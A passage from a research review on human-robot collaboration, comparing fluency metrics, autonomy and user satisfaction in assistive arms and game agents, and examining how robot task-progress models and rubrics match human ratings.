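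Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 18 people prepare tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the person had to work out which one in order to gather the right ingredients. The researchers compared three kinds of motion. *Functional* motion reaches the cup without hitting anything, sometimes by a strange route. *Predictable* motion takes the efficient path that people would expect if they already knew which cup the robot was reaching for. *Legible* motion exaggerates the start of the reach to make the target obvious. To plan it, the robot chooses the path that maximises

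$$\frac{\int P(G \mid \text{motion up to } t)\, f(t)\, dt}{\int f(t)\, dt}$$

where $P$ is the estimated probability that a person would pick out the correct cup, $G$, from the motion so far. The weight $f(t)$ is larger near the start, when a hint is most useful.

Every reach took the same time, so the robot could not gain an advantage by moving faster. When the cups were close together, people identified the right one 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion. They took much longer with functional motion than with either, and one participant who had fallen behind called out, "Wait for me!" The researchers had generated several functional paths and chosen the least legible, so the one they tested was not typical.

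People rated functional motion lower than predictable or legible motion on every questionnaire scale, including a two-item fluency scale taken from Hoffman. Legible motion scored slightly higher than predictable motion for fluency, but the difference was not significant. The researchers also asked people which version was fastest, which was easiest and which they preferred. The combined answers significantly favoured legible motion, and 12 of the 18 participants preferred it overall.

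Concurrent activity wasn't a useful measure in this study because the robot always took longer than the person. The person did all of their work while the robot was moving, so the overlap was just the time they took to gather the ingredients. How soon people understood what the robot was doing best distinguished the three motions, but it isn't one of Hoffman's four measures. Total task time didn't reliably distinguish legible from predictable motion, partly because some people who guessed the cup early looked back to check.

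Dragan and colleagues also found a difference between working with the robot and watching it. Participants tended to say that they would have expected the legible motion, even though the researchers had designed the predictable motion to match expectations. The researchers then showed videos of both motions to 16 people online, who didn't have to work out which cup the robot was reaching for. They chose the predictable motion about 70% of the time. Having to coordinate with the robot apparently changed what people thought of its movements. Someone overseeing a robot from a distance may therefore judge the same reach differently from the person working with it.

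Even when participants' ratings of fluency agree with the metrics on average, they may not agree person by person. In the *Optometrist's Algorithm* study, people adjusted how a robot handed objects to them. Afterwards, robot idle time and functional delay were lower, human idle time was higher, and participants generally said fluency had improved. But perceived fluency had almost no correlation with the change in human idle time (0.096) or functional delay (−0.092). The researchers conclude that the handovers improved but not everyone could perceive it. Another possibility is that people who had just adjusted a robot to their liking were inclined to say it was better, regardless of how much the timing had changed.

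### Who benefits from the waiting

A robot's idle time can be useful to the person it is waiting for. Unhelkar, Siu and Shah (2014), in *Comparative Performance of Human and Mobile Robotic Assistants in Collaborative Fetch-and-Deliver Tasks*, asked 24 people to build a Lego model in a mock car factory. A human assistant and a wheeled robot each brought them parts twice. One hidden difference from a real product is that a person drove the robot to keep its path the same each time.

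Over the two deliveries, participants left the robot waiting for an average of 3.8 seconds before reaching for the tray, compared with 1.0 second for the human assistant. They had noticed the robot coming much earlier (9.0 seconds before it stopped, compared with 1.8), so surprise doesn't explain the delay. But their ratings of fluency did not differ significantly between the two assistants. One participant wrote that they had probably made the robot wait until they were done, and had felt less stressed as a result. Another felt more stressed when the human assistant delivered parts while they were still working.

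Unhelkar and colleagues suggest that people value a human assistant's time more than a robot's, but a factory manager might not. The researchers roughly estimate that a robot serving five workers for twelve hours would spend about 30 minutes longer on its deliveries than a human assistant. A manager would see that as lost productivity, even though the workers might give it as their reason for preferring the robot.

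The experiment also tested a flashing red light, which was on for half the participants. The researchers present the 67% of participants who correctly answered whether the light had been on as evidence that people noticed it, though guessing would produce about 50%. The light had no significant effect on how long the robot waited. But participants who worked with the light on agreed less strongly that they had felt safe and, in one questionnaire, that the robot's actions were consistent. Those statements concern safety and trust, and the paper reports no change in the fluency ratings. With 15 statements to compare, one of the two results could be due to chance. If the light did make people uneasy, neither the timing measures nor the fluency ratings showed it.

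How people can use a wait could also explain some of the disagreement about human idle time. Hoffman's observers may have thought of waiting as rest. Someone sorting items in a laboratory has nothing else to do and may be bored, while a nurse could use the same ten seconds to check on a patient, but the idle-time percentage would be the same. To test this explanation, researchers could give people different things to do while they wait, vary the waits from almost nothing to most of the task, and ask about fluency straight afterwards. A few weeks later, the same people could watch the recordings and rate fluency again as observers.

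## Why the partner with the best score is not always preferred

Completion times and team scores might seem a safer guide to what people want than gaze or timing, because they measure what a human and a robot got done. Assistive robot arms are a good way to test this, because the person using the arm often also oversees it, and someone who needs a robot to feed them is the best judge of how well it does so.

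### Arms that do more of the work

*On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* (Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, 2010) describes a study in which ten people with spinal cord injuries practised picking up household objects with a robot arm for three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. The manual group steered the gripper one direction or rotation at a time. The autonomous group clicked on an object in a camera image, and the arm grabbed it.

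The autonomous group was faster and used fewer commands, but the manual group scored slightly higher on a questionnaire about how the arm affected their lives (2.19 compared with 2.00, on a scale from −3 to 3). In exit interviews, people said they could benefit from the autonomy but had liked being in charge. The small gap in questionnaire scores could easily be due to chance if each group had five people, and the autonomous group scored higher on the self-esteem questions (1.90 compared with 1.70). It is safer to conclude that the autonomy clearly improved efficiency without visibly increasing satisfaction.

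*How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012) appears to describe the same study but reports comparable completion times at the end, with significantly less effort in autonomous mode. The manual group had become much faster with practice, which may explain why the two accounts differ.

An arm can also share control with its user. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani and colleagues (2015) compared two ways of helping people who were steering an arm towards one of three objects with joysticks. *Blending* waits until it is fairly sure which object the person wants, then adds its own movement. The researchers' new method, called early assistance here, helps from the start. It uses the joystick movements to estimate the probability $P(g)$ of each goal, then picks the movement $a$ that minimises the expected cost

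$$\sum_g P(g)\, Q_g(a)$$

where $Q_g(a)$ is the cost of making that movement and then going on to goal $g$. If all three objects are on the left, the arm can move left before it knows which one the person wants.

Ten people with experience in robotics grasped objects faster and moved the joysticks less with early assistance than with blending. They recognised that they were faster, but when asked whether they would like to use each system, they rated early assistance 4.10 out of 7 and blending 4.90. That difference wasn't significant, but they felt significantly more in control with blending. One user said of early assistance, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". Some people who preferred early assistance let the arm move mostly on its own and only nudged it towards the right object. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the arm, and one of them was still faster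 with early assistance.

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) also describes a harder task, in which 22 able-bodied people positioned a fork above one of three bites of food. They were again faster with early assistance than with blending, but this time they also liked early assistance more. Blending couldn't confidently identify the bite 69% of the time, and the hardest part, turning the fork to face down, came first, so people had done most of the difficult work before blending began to help.

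In the same experiment, full autonomy was the fastest method and needed the least joystick movement. People still ranked direct control higher on average, although the difference was not significant. One participant complained that full autonomy "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". Under full autonomy, the algorithm chose the bite and nobody asked which one the person wanted, so the method's success rate could not reflect this complaint.

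Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, tested a feeding robot with ten people who had mobility impairments, and showed videos of it to eight more. In the low-autonomy version, the user decided how the robot should skewer a piece of fruit, how it should bring the fruit to their mouth, and when. In the partly autonomous versions, the robot made one of those three decisions. Participants showed no significant preference between the versions. Automating one decision had not noticeably reduced their effort, so they had little to gain from it. The researchers also added deliberate errors to some of the robot's decisions but ensured that the user's choices always worked, which favoured low autonomy.

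People with more severe limitations gave significantly higher ratings on the questions about autonomy. One wanted to give a single command and let the robot decide everything except its speed. Another participant, who had access to an arm with no autonomous features, said that feeding himself one piece of fruit with it would take about 45 minutes, whereas the trials in the study averaged 1.5 minutes.

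Factory workers may be more willing to hand over decisions, since deciding who fetches a part is probably less personal than deciding what goes into your mouth. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2014) expected that workers with partial authority over who does which job would be efficient and happy to work with a robot. They found that an autonomous robot could outperform a worker, and Javdani and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people will give up control for efficiency.

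| Study | Comparison | Efficiency | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Autonomous or manual arm | Autonomous took less effort | 2.00 or 2.19 (from −3 to 3) |
| Javdani and colleagues, grasping | Early assistance or blending | Early assistance was faster | 4.10 or 4.90 (out of 7) |
| Javdani and colleagues, feeding | Early assistance or blending | Early assistance was faster | People liked early assistance more |
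| Javdani and colleagues, feeding | Full autonomy or direct control | Full autonomy was faster | Direct control ranked higher, not significantly |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Partial or low autonomy | Similar effort | No significant preference |
| Gombolay and colleagues | Robot or worker has authority | Robot could outperform a worker | People accepted less control |

Computed measures can still capture part of what users experience. In *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (2020), 8 people with spinal cord injuries and 12 uninjured people steered a robot arm, and several measures that can be computed during the task correlated with how difficult they found it. A robot could use such measures to decide when to offer help. But users who find a task harder are not necessarily less satisfied. The manual group in the study by Kim and colleagues worked harder but was no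 less satisfied.

### A card game with 241 players

Studies of physical robots rarely involve enough people to separate the possible reasons for these preferences. Software partners are easier to test with many people, so the examples below use them instead of robots.

*Hanabi* is a cooperative card game in which players build stacks of cards in the right order. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and can communicate only through a few kinds of hint, such as pointing out all the cards of one colour. The highest possible score is 25.

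In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) had 241 people play online with two of eight software agents, four games with each. After each set of games, participants rated statements about teamwork, trust and predictability, largely derived from Hoffman's work on fluency. They earned an extra dollar for every point of their average score, so they had reason to value a partner who helped them score.

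Even so, the team's score had a correlation of only 0.35 with the teamwork rating. One of the eight agents chose its moves at random, and without it the correlation fell to 0.20, so the score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. This extends a 2021 study by Siu and others, *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, which found evidence that people don't necessarily prefer the agents their team scores higher with.

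The researchers also had the agents play with one another, to find measures that could predict people's ratings before anyone had played with them. The table gives some of the correlations with the teamwork rating.

| Measure | With the random agent | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the human | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Score with a mix of other agents | 0.37 | 0.05 |
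| Instantaneous coordination | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Variety of actions | −0.09 | 0.30 |
| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| Playing a card known to be playable | 0.42 | 0.17 |

*Instantaneous coordination* is roughly how much one player's move reveals about the partner's next move. It had the strongest relation to the ratings, but the researchers fitted a curve to it and straight lines to the other measures, which favours it in the comparison. Variety of actions was the next best predictor once the random agent was excluded. That agent had the most varied actions and the lowest ratings, so including it hid the relation. Siu and colleagues suggest that players like a partner who does more than discard every turn, but they point out that people in a factory might want a machine to repeat its actions exactly.

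Another reason for caution about these predictors is that a measure taken from games between agents has only one value per agent. The correlations in the right-hand column therefore depend on differences among seven agents, however many people rated them. Anything else that distinguished the popular agents from the unpopular ones could produce the same correlations.

Moves that look irrational seem to lower an agent's teamwork rating. In the fitted model, the rating falls by 9 points, about a quarter of the scale, when the share of moves in which the agent discards a card known to be playable rises by one percentage point. But apart from the random agent, no agent made this mistake in more than about 0.5% of its moves, so the 9-point figure goes beyond the data. Within the range the researchers observed, the drop is about 4.5 points.

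More direct evidence comes from a button that participants could press when they thought their partner's last move was questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, the card was already known to be unplayable. In games between agents, such moves made up about 1% of the total or less.

A good move can also look like a mistake. Siu and colleagues give the example of Move 37 in the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which observers first took for an error and later saw as pivotal. They suggest that in a cooperative game, developers could train an agent to avoid such moves or have someone explain them to the human beforehand. An agent trained to avoid them could be more popular but score lower.

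### High scorers that people liked

Some of the Hanabi agents with the highest teamwork ratings were also among the best players. They used *off-belief learning*, which trains an agent to rely on what the cards and hints reveal rather than on private conventions. The strongest of them averaged 24.2 points when paired with a copy of itself, the highest score of the eight agents. Their ratings showed that people could prefer a learned agent to one that follows handwritten rules, which the 2021 study had left open.

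Another learned agent averaged 23.9 with a copy of itself and did best of all when paired with a mix of other agents, but people rated it poorly. The two agents' scores differ by 0.3 points, so they can't explain why people liked one agent and not the other. The unpopular agent played slightly more cards that were known to be unplayable.

Score and preference can also agree closely. *Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025) used a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two chefs cook and deliver soup. In the first experiment, 59 people compared two agents, one that had learned by playing with itself and one that had learned a wider range of behaviour. In four of the five kitchens, teams delivered more dishes with the second agent and most people preferred it. In the fifth, it had no advantage in deliveries or preference.

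Close agreement between scores and human judgments may only mean that one option was plainly worse, as with the invented ratings of the cup task. When all the partners are reasonably competent, other differences matter more.

### Whose target is it?

Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, compared agents that had the same planning skill but differed in how much they took the human into account. In their game, targets worth different numbers of points move across a circular area. The human clicks on a target to send an avatar after it, while a software agent controls a second avatar. A target disappears once either avatar catches it, and both players' points count towards the team's score.

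The researchers analysed data from 287 people. Each played three-minute rounds with two of the five agents, with at most 5 targets on the screen in one block and at most 15 in the other, and chose a favourite after each block.

| Agent | How it differs | Chosen with 5 targets | Chosen with 15 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Goes for the best targets, whatever the human is doing | 20% | 23% |
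| Omit | Leaves the targets the human is about to catch | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | As Omit, but also stays in the other half of the area | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | As Omit, but waits about as long as the human between targets | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | As Omit, but goes for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

With 5 targets, teams scored highest with the Ignorant agent and slightly lower with the Omit agent. Yet people chose Ignorant in only 20% of its pairings and Omit in 65% of its own. When the two were paired with each other, 82% preferred Omit. With 15 targets, Omit's teams scored slightly higher than Ignorant's, though the difference was not reliable. A developer who chose the agent with the best team score at 5 targets would have gained a few points but ended up with the least popular partner.

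To explain which of two agents each person chose, Mayer and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the differences between the agents. People tended to reject the agent that took more of the targets they were already pursuing. The evidence was very strong with 5 targets but weak with 15, when there was usually another target to catch. People also preferred agents whose scores were closer to their own, and the evidence for this was stronger with 15 targets than with 5. Falling behind the agent seemed to bother people more than getting ahead of it.

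The Bayes factors for the human's and the agent's own scores ranged from about 0.8 to 1.4, so the data hardly favour either answer on whether those scores drove preferences. The paper's conclusion that they did not is therefore too strong. The effects of stealing targets and of unequal scores are also hard to separate, because the Ignorant agent took the most targets from people and scored much more than they did.

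The model predicted people's choices 62% of the time from scores, steals and crossed paths, compared with 50% for guessing. Using participants' ratings of the agents instead raised this to 84% with 5 targets and 81% with 15. This shows that the game records leave out something relevant to people's choices, but the comparison favors the ratings. People gave them just before choosing, and rating one agent as more fun is close to saying which one they would choose.

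### Control, predictability, contribution and blame

People often want a partner to be both predictable and controllable, and a partner that does as it is told is usually both. In their second *Overcooked* experiment, McDonald and Gonzalez separated these qualities by asking 116 people to play with three versions of the same agent. In one, the player could encourage or discourage the agent from delivering dishes and from putting onions in pots. In another, the player could see these settings but not change them. In the third, the settings were hidden.

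After adjusting for the number of dishes delivered, people found the agent with visible settings 1.76 points more predictable than the one with hidden settings on a 21-step scale, but not significantly more enjoyable or effective. Letting people choose the settings as well did not increase predictability further, but it raised enjoyment by 0.83 points and effectiveness by 0.94. Each extra dish was associated with an increase of about 0.63 points in either rating, so control raised the ratings by roughly as much as one and a half extra dishes. In this game, at least, people valued control for more than the predictability it brings.

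However, ratings fell when people thought the agent had not followed its settings, and they fell more steeply when people had chosen those settings themselves. An assistive arm that offers its user a choice and then does something else may therefore annoy the user more than an arm that offers no choice.

McDonald and Gonzalez think people wanted predictability, based on the settings they chose for their final round. In three of the five kitchens, players tended to encourage one behaviour and discourage the other, even though other settings scored as well or better. But the players tried the controls for only three rounds in each kitchen, so they may not have known which settings were best. The target-interception game also provides little evidence about predictability, because all five agents kept to a plan unless a new one was at least 20% better. The researchers added that rule after people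 in pilot tests found the agents erratic.

People's wish to contribute is consistent with their dislike of stolen targets and unequal scores, but a partner can also leave too much to the human. With 15 targets, people's own scores were highest with the Bottom-Feeder, yet they chose it in only 44% of its pairings and rated it the least competent agent. When valuable targets are plentiful, a partner that collects the worthless ones is plainly wasting its time. There was also no good evidence that people preferred an agent because they felt they had contributed more than it had. They seem to have wanted a capable partner that left them a fair share.

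Blame may explain why people judge autonomous robots harshly. In Kim and colleagues' study, people who needed more clicks were much less satisfied with the autonomous arm (a correlation of −0.90), while in the manual group the relation was weak (−0.30). This suggests that users forgive their own mistakes more readily than the robot's, but the figures come from only ten people.

The feeding experiment by Javdani and colleagues gives less clear evidence. Of the eight people who had an autonomous attempt fail, five commented on the algorithm's failure. Of the nineteen who had a failure under direct control, only two commented on their own performance. The researchers conclude that people penalise autonomy more than their own control. But these counts compare blaming the robot with blaming oneself, and several people under direct control blamed the system, the joystick or their view of the plate.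 The difference may simply reflect people's dislike of blaming themselves.

Under shared control, users did not blame the system for the algorithm's mistakes, such as misaligning the fork. This may make shared control more pleasant, but it is a problem if the user also oversees the robot. Someone who mistakes the robot's error for their own won't correct it, and their ratings will make the algorithm look better than it is.

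### How far the games apply to robots

Games let researchers hold almost everything constant, as McDonald and Gonzalez did by giving people the same agent with and without controls. In such games, people can turn down a partner with whom they score more, even when the task is to score points. Players also dislike having their targets stolen, and the physical equivalent is a robot arm taking the cup you were reaching for.

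The effects are unlikely to be the same size with physical robots. A player who rejects the Ignorant agent loses a few points, but someone who rejects an efficient feeding robot may wait for a caregiver or spend 45 minutes on a piece of fruit. Clicking on a target takes almost no effort, whereas steering a robot arm can be exhausting. A software agent can't spill anything or hit anyone, so the games provide no evidence about how people weigh speed against safety.

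Players also spent only a few minutes with their partners, and opinions of a robot can change with practice. One person in the grasping experiment disliked early assistance at first but came to prefer it slightly after learning how it behaved. Skill changes too, and in the three-week study the manual group caught up in task time.

Siu and colleagues argue that if no single measure strongly predicts preferences in a game as restricted as Hanabi, developers are unlikely to find a general-purpose reward for training partners in less restricted settings. Seven competent agents is a small sample to support that claim. But physical robots also differ in speed, noise, reach and risk of injury, which gives people more reasons to disagree with a score.

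## How task progress is scored and how well it matches human ratings

Games such as *Hanabi* have a built-in score, but for most physical tasks someone must first decide how much credit to give an unfinished job.

### Milestones and their weights

Researchers usually score task progress with a rubric that lists milestones and gives points for reaching each one. *TF²-Steering* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot with touch sensors on six tasks, including closing a zipper and wiping a whiteboard. Its method's average "progress success rate" was 9.1 percentage points higher than the strongest competing method's.

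An invented example shows what such an average can hide. A rubric for the whiteboard task gives 0.2 for grasping the eraser, 0.6 for making a first stroke and 1.0 for a clean board. Two policies make ten attempts each. Policy A always makes the first stroke but cleans the board only once. Policy B cleans the board five times and gets no further than grasping the eraser in the other five attempts.

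| Scores for grasp, stroke, clean board | Policy A | Policy B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.60 | A |
| 0.2, 0.5, 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.60 | B |
| 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 0.70 | 0.67 | A |
| 0, 0, 1 (success only) | 0.10 | 0.50 | B |

Taking 0.1 off the first stroke is enough to reverse the order. The reason is easier to see if we write the average as

$$\text{mean progress} = \sum_k (w_k - w_{k-1})\,p_k$$

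where $w_k$ is the score for milestone $k$ (with $w_0 = 0$) and $p_k$ is the share of attempts that reach it. Policy A reaches the three milestones in 100%, 100% and 10% of its attempts, and policy B in 100%, 50% and 50%. Each policy leads at one milestone, so the weights decide which lead counts for more. If one policy reached every milestone at least as often as the other, no set of rising scores could put it behind. Researchers who publish the share of attempts reaching each milestone therefore let readers check whether a ranking depends on the rubric. A lead of 9.1 points in average progress could come from more finished tasks or from more half-finished ones.

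A rubric also needs a rule for progress that the robot later undoes. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) scored recordings of physical robots in two ways. The first score gave permanent credit for each completed action. The second removed credit when an action's result no longer held, for example when an object fell off the shelf. The final scores differed in over a third of the attempts, and the second score fell at least once in over half. Learned policies controlled the robots, so lost progress may be similarly common in the attempts a developer has to score.

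### Votes instead of points

People can avoid choosing weights by comparing attempts directly. RoboArena does this for policies on one type of robot, a Franka arm in a standard hardware setup. According to Liang and colleagues, its evaluators compare policies double-blind and write critiques, and the project combines their preferences into a ranking.

Votes and average progress can rank the same policies differently, because a vote records which attempt was better but not by how much. Suppose we pair the whiteboard attempts at random and each vote goes to the attempt that reached the later milestone. Policy A wins 50% of the pairs, policy B wins 45% and 5% are ties. A leads on votes whatever the rubric's weights, including the weights that put B ahead on average progress.

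The voters' standards also matter. If they think a single stroke is no better than none, half the pairs become ties, B wins 45% and A wins only 5%. Voters can also object to things that no milestone covers. Liang and colleagues note that RoboArena's recordings contain subtle quality and safety errors that are rare in artificially produced failures.

### How a progress model works

A progress model saves people from scoring each attempt by hand. In *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) break the design of these models into choices about inputs, training and outputs.

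The simplest models estimate progress from a single image of the current state. This is fast, but the same image can occur at different stages of a task. If a robot has to put away several objects, picking up the second looks much like picking up the first. A model that receives the recording so far can tell them apart, but it needs more computation. Other models compare two images, usually from before and after an action.

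Most models receive the goal as a sentence, such as "wipe the whiteboard". Sentences are easy to write but can leave out physical details, such as how clean the board has to be. A picture of the finished result or a full demonstration is more specific, but comparing the robot's attempt with it can give the wrong result if the camera angle or layout changes. In simulation, developers can write the goal as code that reads the objects' exact positions.

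People can label training data for task-progress models by scoring frames or marking when one step ends and the next begins. A simulator can compute labels from object positions, and a language model can suggest them. Labels based on elapsed time take the least effort to produce.

A model that scores task progress may output a percentage, a probability of success, a signed change between two moments or a preference between two attempts. For example, a robot that has wiped half the board and is holding the eraser firmly might have progress of 0.5, a 0.9 probability of eventually succeeding and a near-zero probability of having already succeeded. A developer who mistakes one of these quantities for another will misread the number even if the model is accurate.

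### Why later comes to mean better

To label a successful demonstration from the clock, researchers divide each frame's time $t$ by the total time $T$. Halfway through a 20-second demonstration, the label is 0.5. A model $f$ trained to minimise squared error on these labels learns to predict the average label of frames that look alike:

$$f(x) = E\left[\frac{t}{T} \,\middle|\, x\right]$$

For a frame $x$ that shows a half-clean board, the average will probably be near the middle, which is what the developer wants. But the label also rises by 0.2 if the demonstrator stops for four seconds to answer a question. And because every demonstration ends in success, the model never receives a late frame in which the board is still dirty. It can reduce its training error by using anything that changes with time, such as how far the arm has travelled. A robot that sweeps an empty gripper across the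 board could then get a high score for its movement even though it cleans nothing.

Researchers try to break the link between progress scores and elapsed time by altering the demonstrations. Some play the video backwards and label it with falling progress. This teaches the model that scores can go down, but Liang and colleagues point out that a real setback, such as a dropped object, happens forwards in time. Others cut videos short or pair them with the wrong instruction. A wrong instruction teaches the model to check which task the robot is doing, which is different from noticing that the robot put the right object in the wrong place.

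### Shuffled frames and value-order correlation

GVL, an early progress model, shuffles the video frames and prompts a vision-language model, without further training, to estimate how complete the task is in each one. Shuffling prevents the model from simply giving each successive frame a higher score.

Researchers commonly test such models with *value-order correlation* (VOC), which measures how well the estimates follow the true order of the frames. If four frames in order receive estimates of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.9, the rank correlation is 0.8, because only the middle two are swapped.

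VOC makes sense for successful demonstrations, where the task usually advances with time. On a recording where the robot drops the object halfway through, a high VOC would be a fault. VOC also can't show that a model has learned more than the passage of time. Liang and colleagues compared 27 evaluators with a control based only on elapsed time, not the video. The control had a perfect VOC of 1.000, higher than all 27 evaluators.

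### Robo-Dopamine

*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) relies less on elapsed time. People mark the frames where each sub-task ends, and the researchers give every sub-task an equal share of the total progress, in effect a rubric with equal weights. If a task has four steps, a two-second grasp and a twenty-second insertion are each worth 25%. Within each step, progress still rises with time.

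The model compares an earlier state $p$ with a later state $q$, given images of the start and the goal. If $\Phi$ is progress from 0 to 1, it learns to predict the *hop*

$$H = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\Phi_q-\Phi_p}{1-\Phi_p} & \text{if progress rises} \\[2ex] \dfrac{\Phi_q-\Phi_p}{\Phi_p} & \text{if it falls} \end{cases}$$

If progress rises from 0.5 to 0.75, it covers half of the remaining distance, so the hop is 0.5. If it falls from 0.5 to 0.25, half of the progress made is lost, so the hop is −0.5. Accumulated errors could push a sum of plain differences above 1 or below 0, but a chain of hops can't leave that range. The final estimate averages the running total from the hops with two direct comparisons, one to the start and one to the goal.

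On frames from seven sets of recordings, the larger version of the model, using several cameras, had an average VOC between 0.94 and 0.96, compared with 0.12 to 0.20 for GVL. On their own recordings of successful attempts, Liang and colleagues measured 0.788 for GVL and 0.389 for the single-camera version of the same model, for which Tan and colleagues had measured 0.89 to 0.92. The comparison isn't exact, because Liang and colleagues calculated the correlation differently and ran GVL on a much newer language model. Still, a model's VOC in one paper is clearly a poor guide to its VOC on another group's robots.

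Tan and colleagues also tested whether their model recognises unfinished work. They recorded 180 attempts at stacking blocks, folding a T-shirt and clearing a desk, split equally between successes, partial successes and failures. The multi-camera model classified 92.8% correctly, compared with 83.9% for GPT-5, 81.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 37.2% for GVL. GVL did only slightly better than giving the same answer every time, which would score 33.3%.

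The general-purpose models often classified near misses as successes. With one camera, Tan and colleagues' model scored 83.9%, the same as GPT-5, so its whole lead comes from the extra views. That is plausible for folding and stacking, where a gripper can easily hide the result from a single camera. Tan and colleagues instead credit the lead to training on progress data.

### Robometer and an independent test

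Robometer uses one network to estimate the progress at each frame, whether the task has succeeded, and which of two attempts is better. It was trained on more than a million robot recordings, including failed and poor attempts, which should make it less dependent on the assumption that later frames show more progress.

Liang and colleagues tested Robometer and the other models on 1,117 videos covering 52 tasks and five kinds of robot. Annotators marked when the robot completed, lost or regained each part of a task, and a program turned these events into a progress score over time. The table shows three of the tests. *Final ranking* uses Kendall's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, to measure whether more complete attempts at the same task end with higher scores. *Setback detection* combines the share of real setbacks a model detects with the share of its detections that are real,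 on a scale from 0 to 1. RoboReward grades each attempt from 1 to 5. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model, received the frames in order.

| Evaluator | VOC | Final ranking | Setback detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| RoboReward | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |
| GVL | 0.788 | 0.271 | 0.240 |
| Robo-Dopamine (8B, one camera) | 0.389 | 0.263 | 0.211 |
| Robometer | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 |
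| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |

The best models are useful for sorting finished attempts. When Liang and colleagues selected the tenth of attempts that Robometer, RoboReward or GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest, complete successes were about twice as common as in a random selection. A developer with thousands of recordings could save a lot of viewing time this way.

The same models are much worse at detecting setbacks. Robometer detected 26% of the one-second intervals in which progress dropped, and only 18% of the drops it reported were real. RoboReward detected 4%, although it sorts finished attempts well. In one recording, a robot putting books back knocked the shelf over after 19.6 seconds. Five of the nine models plotted lowered their scores, but two ended with higher scores than before the shelf fell.

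General-purpose models recognised drops fairly often, but they were hardly more likely than usual to report a setback when a robot put an object in the wrong place. A wrong placement involves the same grasp, movement and release as a correct one, so the model has to check the destination against the instruction to detect the error. A human overseer who had asked for the cup on the top shelf would immediately notice it on the bottom one.

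None of the models could report when a camera view showed too little to judge. Over a third of the single-camera views gave only partial or insufficient evidence. When a view showed nothing of the task, most models that compared two frames still reported progress. Extra cameras helped Robo-Dopamine, which has a separate input for each view, but not a model that received all the views tiled into one image.

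### SPECTRA and the fifteen raters

Completion labels can't show whether a score matches people's opinion of how well the robot did the job. Genua and colleagues tested for this match with fifteen raters and only simulated robots, comparing a progress-based score with SPECTRA, their own measure of how precisely a robot positions objects.

SPECTRA starts from 30 successful demonstrations of each task, which a scripted planner produces in simulation. It divides each demonstration into sub-tasks and each sub-task into ten parts, then records the positions and angles of the objects and the gripper relative to one another. Where the demonstrations differ by less than about 4 mm, SPECTRA treats the relation as a constraint. A peg has to line up with its hole, for example, but a sphere can face any way. A new attempt incurs a cost only when it strays outside a tolerance set from the demonstrations'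 own variation. The final score is

$$Q = \gamma\, e^{-\bar c/2}$$

where $\bar c$ is the average cost and $\gamma$ is 1 if the objects end up in acceptable positions and 0 if they don't. A perfect attempt scores 1, and one with an average cost of 0.5 scores 0.78.

The raters watched 15 attempts at each of seven tasks, and 81 of the 105 attempts succeeded. They saw the attempts in random order, without knowing which policy was running, and scored each one from 1 (failure) to 5 (perfect).

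| Agreement between raters | All 105 attempts | 81 successes |
|---|---|---|
| ICC, single rater | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| ICC, average of all raters | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.76 | 0.52 |

Krippendorff's alpha is another measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. On both measures, individual raters agreed much less when the obvious failures were excluded. The average rating of the successes was still very reliable, so rater error can't explain a low correlation with that average.

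The progress-based score came from PRM-as-a-Judge, a toolkit that turns a progress model's output over time into measures of efficiency, stagnation, setbacks and recovery. Genua and colleagues adapted its progress model to each task with 50 demonstrations. They also gave the videos to Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, with the same instructions they gave the raters. The table gives rank correlations with the average human rating.

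| Measure | All 105 attempts | 81 successes | 9 successful peg insertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPECTRA | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Progress-based score | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.28 | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Shorter path | not compared | 0.42 | −0.44 |
| Less jerk | not compared | 0.33 | −0.55 |

Comparing all 105 attempts gives SPECTRA an advantage, because it scores zero for any attempt that fails the position part of the task's own success check, while the progress model and Qwen3-VL had to detect failure from images. Comparing only the 81 successes is fairer, although SPECTRA still had the exact positions of the objects.

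Among successful attempts, the progress-based score predicted the ratings less well than the length of the gripper's path did. The score can detect when a robot hesitates or goes backwards, but much of what the raters cared about apparently happened while the task was advancing normally. The seven within-task correlations average only 0.10 for the progress-based score, compared with 0.57 for SPECTRA, so the weak result doesn't come from mixing different tasks together.

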